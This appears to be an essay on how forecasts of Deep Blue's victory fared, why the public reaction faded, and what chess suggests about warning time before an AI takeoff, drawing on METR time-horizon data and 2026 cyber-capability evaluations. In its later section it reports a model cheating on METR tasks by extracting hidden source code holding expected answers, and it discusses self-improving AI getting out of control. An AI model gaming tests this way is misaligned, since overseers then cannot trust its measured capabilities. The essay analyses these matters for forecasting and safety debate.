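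Hyatt thought the people in Edmonton had meant a match for the world title, and he had about twenty games in mind. Under the same model with draws, a machine rated 100 points below the champion has about a 9 per cent chance of winning a six-game match but only about a 2 per cent chance over twenty games. The people surveyed may therefore have been forecasting something harder than winning the six-game match IBM eventually staged.

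### Why specialists distrusted the line

Levy had himself fitted the line to eighteen years of results, but he still predicted 2014. Explaining to the Computer History Museum why he had doubted Deep Blue before the 1997 match, he said that over many years he had become used to "people predicting progress faster than it came". He had already won two bets against computer scientists who were too optimistic. But those scientists had been guessing, so their failures were poor evidence against a line fitted to actual results.

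In 1989 Hyatt had predicted 2000, but by March 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely, for a technical reason. For a couple of years he had been puzzling over the isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it and no enemy pawns able to stop it. Such a pawn wins some games and is a fatal weakness in others. A strong human can usually tell which, but a program could not search far enough ahead to see the pawn created, the pieces rearranged around it and the outcome. Two weeks earlier his own program had rated one as an advantage, then become so tied up in defending it that it was lucky to draw. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, where rooks usually belong, long after it was needed elsewhere.

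Yet in the same discussion Hyatt put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines. At the trend of 50 points a year, that gap would close in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999. This projection was much more accurate than the date he reached from his knowledge of the programs' flaws.

*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) describes a conference panel that year at which two University of Alberta professors made similar arguments. Schaeffer, who later reported on the 1997 match, expected that existing methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up positions that a computer did not understand at all, even if it ran a thousand times faster. Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten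 years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five.

These specialists described the weaknesses accurately, and IBM had to work on them before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But you can't tell from a list of current faults how quickly people will fix them. Earlier programs had a worse fault, the horizon effect, in which a machine gives up pawns and pieces because doing so pushes an inevitable loss just beyond the depth it can search. Programmers reduced the problem by searching captures and forced lines further, a method Deep Blue later used. The rating trend already reflected twenty years of such repairs, so anyone who expected it to stall had to explain why the next faults would be harder to fix than the earlier ones.

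Hyatt made a respectable argument that deep calculation would carry a program past masters and perhaps international masters, but that players like Kasparov could survive the tactics and then exploit the program's general-purpose rules. If so, the trend would flatten just below the champion. Each doubling of speed did bring fewer rating points than before, but research machines still gained more than 40 points a year because their speed grew enormously and their chess knowledge improved.

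### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares the main forecasts with 1997, the year of the match, and with 2006, the later of AI Impacts' two dates for the crossing point. Where a forecaster gave a deadline, the table uses it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Year given | Against 1997 | Against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Judgement | 1968 | 29 years early | 38 early |
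| Levy's line | 1986 | Ratings trend | 1994 | 3 early | 12 early |
| McCarthy | 1989 | Known methods, expected hardware | 1999 | 2 late | 7 early |
| Survey median | 1989 | Various | About 2000 | 3 late | 6 early |
| Survey average | 1989 | Various | 2005 | 8 late | 1 early |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 late | 8 late |
| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | Points per ply | 1992 at the earliest | 5 early | 14 early |
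| Kurzweil | 1990 | Computing speed | 2000 | 3 late | 6 early |
| Marsland | 1991 | Advances in hardware | 2016 | 19 late | 10 late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Faults in programs | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 late | 4 to 14 late |

An error of a few years matters more in a short forecast than in a long one. Levy's line put the victory eight years away, and it took eleven. The builders' most hopeful forecast was two years, when the victory was nearly seven years away, so their miss was worse than it looks in the table.

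Forecasts that used a trend in ratings or hardware mostly did well when judged against the 1997 match, while those that started from the faults of programs at the time did badly. If the target date is 2006 instead, the ranking changes, with the survey average almost exactly right and Levy's line twelve years early.

The 1997 match is a fairer test of Levy's line than the 2006 date, because he plotted the best machines of any kind, while the 2006 date comes from home programs. The survey average was partly lucky, since it combines answers as far apart as 1994 and 2014. But anyone who took the question to mean a machine clearly better than the champion can reasonably dispute the 1997 answer, and Levy thought Kasparov was still slightly stronger that year.

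Ten forecasts are too few to establish which method is best, and they are not a random selection. People remember predictions that came true or failed spectacularly, and they also improve them in the retelling. The chronology in Kurzweil's 1990 book gave 2000, but at the symposium in 2000 he said that he had calculated 1998 and been "overly conservative by one year". A year earlier, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* had already credited the book with forecasting 1998. The chronology mostly gives round dates for future events, so he may well have given the more exact year elsewhere in the book. But Levy's forecast of 1994 seems to have become 1997 in the retelling. Soon after the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of such predictions to see who had been nearly right, and by how much. The survey is less open to this problem because its organisers did not choose people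 for having been right.

Finally, a rating trend could only suggest how strong the best machine would be if someone kept paying for one. The date of the victory also depended on IBM, which funded the special hardware and put up the money that persuaded Kasparov to play. Programs running on home computers were still rated several hundred points below him in 1997. If IBM had stopped after Deep Thought, a machine might not have beaten a reigning champion in a match until 2006, when Deep Fritz defeated Kramnik. The Edmonton average would then have been wrong by one year.

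## Whether the shock led to any response

Two weeks after his defeat, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that IBM owed mankind a rematch. By Hsu's account, IBM was willing at first and hoped to keep working with him, but it lost interest after he hinted that the match had been unfair. Kasparov's own calls for a rematch soon died down, according to Hoekenga's 2007 thesis. Deep Blue's three main designers moved to financial modelling and data mining, and two left the company before long. IBM kept developing the line of supercomputers that Deep Blue had run on. By 2007 the most powerful of them, Blue Gene/L, was 4,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory was using it to model nuclear explosions.

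### Money for chess research dried up

The clearest effect on research funding was to make it harder to get. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Charles Leiserson's group had built Star Socrates, Deep Blue's main computer rival in the months before the matches with Kasparov. The group used chess to test Cilk, a programming language for computers with many processors, because a chess search splits into irregular branches that are hard to divide among processors. Sponsors had always been reluctant to pay for game playing. After the match, Leiserson found it nearly impossible to attract any, and the team broke up. He told Hoekenga that once somebody has a success like IBM's, "the interest goes to zero afterwards".

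Leiserson thought people had closed the subject for a bad reason. Unlike the sound barrier, which is a physical limit, one champion's strength is an arbitrary point on a scale that machines were already climbing. By 2007 few universities still worked on computer chess, and many American programmers had turned to other games, such as Go, bridge and Othello. Hydra beat Michael Adams in 2005 far more convincingly than Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, but its victories got only an occasional magazine article. ChessTech's *Deep Blue anniversary quasi unnoticed* (2022) says sponsors lost interest in human chess too, but gives no figures.

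Hoekenga mentions no law, public inquiry or government programme resulting from the match. She was writing about chess, philosophy and computer science, so she could easily have missed a minor official response. A major one would probably have come up in her interviews with seven researchers and philosophers, a museum curator and a chess programmer.

### Players adopted the programs they could buy

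Chess players changed their habits more than anyone else. In May 1987 one in four players registered with the United States Chess Federation refused to face computers in tournaments. Hoekenga writes that after Deep Blue's victory, grandmasters and weaker players began to train with computers much more seriously. Accusations of cheating changed too. Kasparov had suspected that a human was helping Deep Blue, but when Veselin Topalov played for the world title in 2006, he accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of getting moves from a computer in his private bathroom.

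It is harder to say how much of this the match caused. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked for its effects on the quality of human play. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the tournament games of the twenty best players, the twenty best under 20 and the twenty best over 65. They compared every move from the eleventh to the sixtieth, more than 11.6 million decisions in all, with the choice of Stockfish 16, a program far stronger than any human.

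The best players mostly improved steadily over the whole period, without the spurts researchers had expected when strong programs for personal computers arrived in the late 1990s and neural network programs in the late 2010s. Only juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, probably because they had better access to computers and to chess knowledge on the internet. The record for youngest grandmaster fits this. Bobby Fischer earned the title at fifteen and a half in 1958, and nobody younger managed it until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

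The top players' share of ideal moves had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available program, compared with 0.18 for the seniors. Two things that both rise for forty years will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so this is weak evidence that programs taught the champions. An earlier study of world champions, which Bilalić and colleagues cite, found faster improvement in the mid to late 1990s, but neither result points to May 1997 in particular. Bilalić and colleagues left Deep Blue out of their list of programs because no player could practise against it.

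Later events in Go suggest that access to a strong program affects players more than seeing one win. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. According to research that Bilalić and colleagues summarise, the quality of professional play stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program of the same type appeared. Quality then rose by half a percentage point within a year and by two points within two years. South Korean players who could not use the program during their military service did not improve significantly.

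### Newspapers did not start writing more about AI

The best long record of the wider public's view of AI is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes or fears it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

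That share fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, and was lowest in 1995. It rose steeply only from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz describe no surge around 1997, and they are unsure what caused the later rise. It followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting, partly organised by Horvitz, where computer scientists debated whether to limit some AI research.

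Fast and Horvitz found that chess was among the keywords most closely tied to AI in articles from 1995 to 1999, alongside Mars, the Hubble telescope and computer games. The keywords they print for 2000 to 2004 include drones, vacuum cleaners and nanotechnology but not chess. They print only a sample for each period, so chess may have been further down the list.

Fear of losing control of AI also became more common, but mostly in the last years of the study, when it appeared in more than three times the share of AI articles that it had in the 1980s. The workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a brief rise in 1997 might be too small to detect. The search may also have missed some coverage, since it excluded articles that called Deep Blue a chess computer and never used the phrase "artificial intelligence". The study also covers only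 one newspaper, which cannot represent the whole press. It rules out a large and lasting increase in that paper's attention to AI after the match, but it does not rule out a few months of worry.

People still remembered the machine. About half of respondents recognised its name in a 2000 celebrity survey, run by a company that measures how familiar the public is with performers and characters. The Foresight Institute reports that Deep Blue came out level with the actress Carmen Electra and slightly ahead of the television host Larry King. Hoekenga adds that it also matched Batman and beat Count Chocula, a cartoon vampire on a cereal box. Since so many people knew the name but coverage of AI saw no lasting rise, most people seem to have treated the match as entertainment. The fame eventually faded too, and ChessTech reports that the twenty-fifth anniversary in 2022 passed with little more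 than a few tweets.

### Why the shock faded

One reason is that people stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence. Henry Lieberman, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told Hoekenga that this happens to AI regularly. Turning scanned pages into editable text was once a hard problem in AI, but once the software came free with every scanner, people saw it as just another feature. He compared it to a magic trick that stops seeming magical once you see how it works.

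With Deep Blue, the process started before the match was over. IBM said publicly that the machine did not use artificial intelligence, because it did not imitate human thought. In a paper written shortly before the match, the computer scientist Richard Korf objected that AI should include any method that lets a machine do an intelligent task. Otherwise, he feared, the field would be left with only its failures. His paper appeared in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), the proceedings of a workshop on what the match meant for AI. The volume also includes "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

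The other reason is that the defeat harmed almost nobody. Kasparov remained world champion until another human beat him in 2000. Clubs and tournaments carried on, and players who disliked computers could avoid them. When reporters asked the philosopher John Searle about the blow to human dignity, he replied that he also owned a car that could go faster than anyone can run. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, remembered the weeks after the match mainly for the many articles telling readers not to worry about computers being able to think.

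Perhaps those articles were right, and the world responded so little because a chess machine called for little response. Deep Blue could only play chess, and most of its strength came from chips that were useless for anything else. Even Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than most people, largely agrees. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. So when a machine first does something that looks like a sign of general intelligence, there was probably a narrower way to do it. He sees Deep Blue's victory as some evidence of progress in AI, but mostly as evidence that chess was easier than people had thought.

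On that view, people who had believed Kasparov's 1989 claim that a machine able to beat the champion could also write the best plays should have dropped that belief after the match, not panicked about playwriting. Dropping it wouldn't have been moving the goalposts, because the match refuted their theory of what chess required.

The same reasoning did not support the comforting conclusions people drew about other tasks, because experts who had misjudged how hard chess was might have misjudged those tasks too. After the match Patrick Wolff, the former American champion, said that machines could now do in other ways what had once required human intelligence, and asked "how many things are like that?" Few people seem to have pursued his question. In 2007 Hoekenga wrote that computers still had a long way to go before they could converse comfortably or write a decent screenplay. That was true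 at the time, but chatbots were conversing comfortably within about fifteen years. The interviews she collected contain many reasons why chess had been easy but hardly any estimates of when computers would manage the harder tasks. One exception was Don Dailey, who had worked on Leiserson's team. He expected Go to follow chess soon, because he had seen strong chess players wrongly assume that their lead over computers was permanent.

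### How people notice gradual change

Psychologists have tested some of this with the climate, where the underlying change is also slow. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and two colleagues showed people either a yes-or-no record or a continuous one, in the experiments on frozen lakes and winter temperatures. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary of the research, gives the main results:

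| Experiment | Measure | Yes-or-no record | Continuous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town, 766 people | Impact of climate change, out of 10 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Five real lakes, 235 people | Impact of climate change, out of 10 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Fictional town, 392 people | Share who saw a sudden shift | 73% | 56% |

The abstract of *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* gives a slightly different number of participants and an overall effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent range of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the yes-or-no graph rated the impact higher than about 66 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The effect is reliable but not huge. More than half of the people who saw the smooth temperature record also thought they saw a sudden shift. In both groups, people who thought they saw a shift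 rated the impact higher than those who did not.

The trends matched, so the form of the data must have made the difference, and this finding probably applies to chess too. But the participants rated a graph immediately after seeing it, and nobody asked them a year later whether they were still concerned.

A yes-or-no record is also less useful for following progress in chess than for following winters on a lake. A lake can freeze one year and not the next, but once a machine has beaten the champion, the answer stays "yes". The question that had drawn everyone's attention could therefore no longer measure progress after May 1997. This kind of measure had made progress look sudden, and it now made progress look finished, even though the top rating on the Swedish list rose by almost 1,200 points between 1997 and 2023.

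Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how soon unusual temperatures stop seeming remarkable, which is closer to the fading. According to *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, a later study of weather and mood, they found that people's idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years. However, people went on expressing as much negative feeling about extreme temperatures after they stopped finding them unusual.

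If chess players' expectations also took five years to adjust, someone following home programs, which improved by 50 points a year, would always have compared them with programs about 250 points weaker and never felt the whole climb of some 2,000 points. No one has measured whether expectations about machines adjust that quickly, and there is no particular reason to expect the figure for weather to apply. People experience weather every day, while most never played a strong chess program.

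The finding about mood applies least to chess. Hot weather still makes people miserable after they stop remarking on it, so their silence hides a continuing harm. Chess computers were doing little harm by the time people got used to them, so we can't infer from people's calm after 1997 whether they would have stayed calm if the machines had been doing damage.

### Whether anything could serve as an alarm

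Yudkowsky's essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He points out that a fire alarm, which is usually false, is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, and that people respond to it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that no advance in AI will do the same for concern about AGI, because critics will always be able to say that the task was easier than it looked, as they said of chess. He thought AlphaGo was more informative than Deep Blue because its methods were more general, but he conceded that nobody knows when to expect AGI after a victory at Go.

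Yudkowsky also looked at what AI researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. Some wanted to see how to build it with the tools they had. Some were waiting for their work to stop feeling difficult, which will not happen at the frontier, because companies pay researchers to do what is still hard. Others wanted a machine that seemed intelligent to them in the ways they could not yet explain. He objects that each of these signs would come when AGI had already arrived or was about to.

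Yudkowsky also did not trust experts to give warning. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to achieve it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. At a conference where a panel of leading AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a program reached about 70.

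These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but he chose them for that reason. In chess, people who used the ratings did better than his argument suggests, and some predicted the date to within a few years a decade ahead. Chess gives stronger support to his social argument. The 1997 match came about as close to common knowledge as a technical event can, with front pages, television bulletins and a webcast that millions followed, yet it didn't make fear respectable. Charles Krauthammer did write that people should be afraid, but ten years later Hoekenga said Krauthammer's headline had been chosen boldly "and perhaps foolhardily".

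Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misunderstood even ordinary alarms. People often ignore them. When people do leave a building, she thinks it is usually because someone in authority expects them to, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm has woken them up. An alarm can also make caution less embarrassing by giving people something to point to besides their own fear. Other evidence can do the same to varying degrees, and she thought people worried about AI already had some, such as the language model GPT-3 and a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent.

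She also gives several cases of how people have responded to other dangers:

- A few scientists worried about certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the concern grew into a conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end.
- Researchers were already investigating damage to the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed.
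- The bombing of Hiroshima was as clear a signal as anyone could imagine, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

Grace offers these tentatively, as cases she happens to know something about. They show that people can respond to a danger without a single decisive alarm. They don't show how often this works, because dangers that nobody took seriously in time are less likely to come to mind as examples of caution. Unlike Deep Blue's victory, the ozone and DNA cases also involved a particular chemical or experiment that people could stop. Grace makes a similar point about Hiroshima when she asks what "evacuating" would have meant. In 1997, even a reader who followed Krauthammer's advice to be afraid had nothing obvious to do next.

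The lack of response to Deep Blue therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky can say that the most widely noticed event in AI up to then failed to make concern acceptable. Grace can answer that people had little specific to be concerned about at the time, and that concern grew later, as the *New York Times* record shows, without any single event that everyone accepted as the signal.

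Her most practical observation is that people build fire alarms, and decide what the bell will mean, before there is a fire. Someone who writes a cautious rule well in advance doesn't look frightened, and people who later follow the rule can say they are only following it. She suggests that individuals can do the same by announcing beforehand which development would make them act. The chess forecasters had forty years to do this. They argued about when a machine would beat the champion and bet money on how soon one would beat David Levy, but none of them seems to have said what anybody should do after a machine won.

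## Whether an AI takeoff would give usable warning

Anyone who wants to write a rule before a danger arrives needs some idea of how long there is to write it. The chess record suggests a simple estimate. If a measure rises steadily, then

W = G / r

where W is the warning time, G is the gap between the best machine and the best human, and r is how much of that gap the machine closes in a year. The warning is useful only if W is longer than the time people need to notice the trend, agree on a response and carry it out.

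### The same climb at two speeds

In the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had a rating of 2552 on the American scale, about 350 points below Kasparov. At 50 points a year, closing that gap would take seven years, and Deep Blue won its match seven years later. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows Deep Blue's strength to within 100 points. A government that needed three years to pass a law, hire inspectors and begin enforcement would have been ready four years before the match if it had started in 1990.

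Now suppose the machine gained 500 points a year. The trend would be just as smooth, but the warning time would be about eight months. A government that started on the same day would finish more than two years after the crossing point. By then the machine would be 1,150 points ahead, and the champion could expect to score about one point in 750 games.

| | At chess's pace | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
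| Gain per year | 50 points | 500 points |
| Climb from beginner (800) to champion (2800) | 40 years | 4 years |
| Warning time from 350 points behind | 7 years | 8 months |
| Machine's expected score goes from 10% to 90% | 15 years | 18 months |
| Machine's chance of winning a six-game match goes from 10% to 90% | 5 years | 6 months |
| Gap at which a three-year response must start | 150 points | 1,500 points |

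The last row is the most awkward for governments. A machine 150 rating points behind the champion already scores 30 per cent against him, so people can see why they should prepare. At the faster pace, a government would have to begin its three years of work when the machine was 1,500 points behind and still playing worse than an average club player.

The measurements would also have to come out more often. A yearly list is fine for tracking a machine that gains 50 points a year, but if the machine gained 500, the list could show it 350 points behind in one edition and 150 ahead in the next.

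The formula also assumes a constant rate. If a machine initially gained 50 points a year and that rate doubled smoothly every year, it would close a 350-point gap in about two and a half years instead of seven.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky made of chess and Go

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the chess trend while arguing about takeoff. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess programs' strength over time and say whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion, and could not remember anyone saying that the trend was breaking upwards or that there had been a surprise. Christiano then posted the SSDF ratings, which he considered smooth progress. He added that the last entry was probably from the first version with a neural network, so the full effect might not show yet. Later lists mostly support his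 view. Between 2013 and 2020, when neural networks arrived, the top rating rose by an average of 47 points a year, slightly less than usual.

Go was harder for Christiano to explain. Its programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is a unit of handicap. He first thought that DeepMind's programs had put Go five or six years ahead of that trend, but raised the figure as he worked through the numbers:

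- DeepMind's ratings put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself by playing against itself, about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012.
- The earlier rate of progress was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth.
- It had taken only about five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule.
- At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate gains at the top.

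His best guess, after weighing all this, was that AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead. AI Impacts looked for a jump of that size in chess and did not find one.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because he suspected that someone might have chosen it in hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano answered that the Go graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success. He explained the jump by saying that very few people had been working on Go, so a well-funded team could make a lot of progress quickly. He expected fewer surprises from AI as a whole, which was already turning into a large industry.

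*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from before 1987 to 2017. Go players therefore had decades of notice that machines were improving. But anyone who extrapolated the trend would have predicted superhuman play about ten years too late, and W = G / r would have overestimated the time they had left.

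Yudkowsky's main objection was that such measures need not predict effects, even when the trends are smooth. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers later find the right measure and see that its growth rate never changed.

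Christiano expected the effects to be gradual. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. As Alexander points out, world output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be an unmistakable sign. Governments would then have time to study slightly weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrived. If AI instead went straight from modest effects to enormous ones, the necessary work would have to be finished in advance.

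Yudkowsky also doubted that people would use the time. His example was Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves while regulators kept to their usual pace and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories. In terms of the formula, he was saying the response time is long even when the trend is clear.

### The time-horizon trend

The closest thing general AI has to a rating list comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each takes a skilled person. METR then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. This resembles an Elo rating, which indicates the strength of opponent against whom a player would score 50 per cent.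 GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, with results for models going back to 2019. By February 2026 it had reached ordinary news bulletins. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the chart had been causing excitement and unease among people who follow AI "for many months". The measure had therefore been rising well before most of the public heard of it, much as the ratings on SSDF's list had.

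Forecasters can calculate a warning time from a doubling time. One researcher interviewed in the summer of 2025 suggested putting the arrival of a 40-hour horizon, a full working week, "on a calendar". Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over four doublings. Coast FM gave the doubling time as roughly seven months, which puts the date in early 2028. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which puts it around the end of 2026. The faster pace removes a year of warning, and someone who started with the slower figure would have learned this only after much of the time had passed.

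By then the measure was running short of hard tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, but even the new set contained few that the latest models could not do. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, so nobody could tell from them whether the model had passed 40 hours.

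As in chess, the rate of progress is more certain than the level reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that error would move the date at which they cross a given threshold by about five months.

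The steps along a straight line on METR's chart also may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from the pace over the first range would have overestimated the pace over the second.

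Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

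Results from ordinary work also suggest a larger remaining gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

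This is the best argument that more warning time remains than METR's chart implies. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmarks, it would lag them by about 20 months. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly, in which case the lag will grow. His evidence for OpenAI's pace covers only June to October 2026, so it is too early to rely on this difference in pace.

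### Seven months ahead in hacking

Computer security is a better test of Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views than chess, because skill at hacking can do harm. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and companies were suddenly spending far more on looking for them.

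This seven-month jump was tiny by the standards of computer chess. The program Rybka put the Swedish list four years ahead of its trend in 2008, and AI Impacts would not count a seven-month lead as a discontinuity. But Epoch's trend line starts in early 2025, so seven months is roughly half the period it covers. The people who had to repair the software were also working on a timescale of months, so a jump that looks trivial against a forty-year record can use up most of the time available to respond.

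Specialists had seen the trend before April. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI hacking since 2023. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up at a time when performance was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, noted that models had shown sophisticated skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a notable jump in February 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but did cross a threshold. He wrote that the people now taking the danger seriously "were warned, but refused to believe."

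The response was quick but came late. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies in a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Epoch found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the maintainers of curl, heavily checked software used across the internet, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

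This extra time came from one company's decision to hold a model back. Defenders could have acted on the trend in 2023, or by 2025 at the latest, but the large effort began only once the dangerous model existed. The extra time could also last only until someone else caught up. In June Epoch named ExploitBench as one of the new benchmarks still hard enough to separate the best models. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent on it and said the model would reach all paying ChatGPT customers within days.

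AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. These results are more like those of chess matches, because a model either takes over the network or fails. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended range. It also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all 10. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not yet say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

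The security firm Irregular built a similar test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Epoch AI lists the share of runs each model completed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, completed none. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 36.7 per cent. The test gives no credit for part of an attack, so a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came.

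The evidence partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. As Christiano expected, weaker systems came first, the measures rose beforehand, and the early systems were useful enough for defenders to learn from. But no one could tell from the measures when a model would become too dangerous to release, and most of the response came only after such a model existed, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. On CyScenarioBench, a model that never succeeded was released less than seven months before one that succeeded more than a third of the time.

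The heads of AI companies also reacted in September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI down. MIT Technology Review Japan's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) asked whether they wanted to reduce risk or to limit damage to their own companies. It also concluded that the hacking incident behind the alarm was caused by a badly trained, defective model rather than one that had become too clever. If so, people again reacted more to a dramatic event than to years of measurements, and the event was again a poor guide to how capable the machines were.

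### Whether researchers expect to see it coming

The trend that matters most for a takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself to get out of control very quickly. Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that people will be able to measure the progress in between. He conceded that this progress would be extremely fast if the ability developed the way AlphaZero's did.

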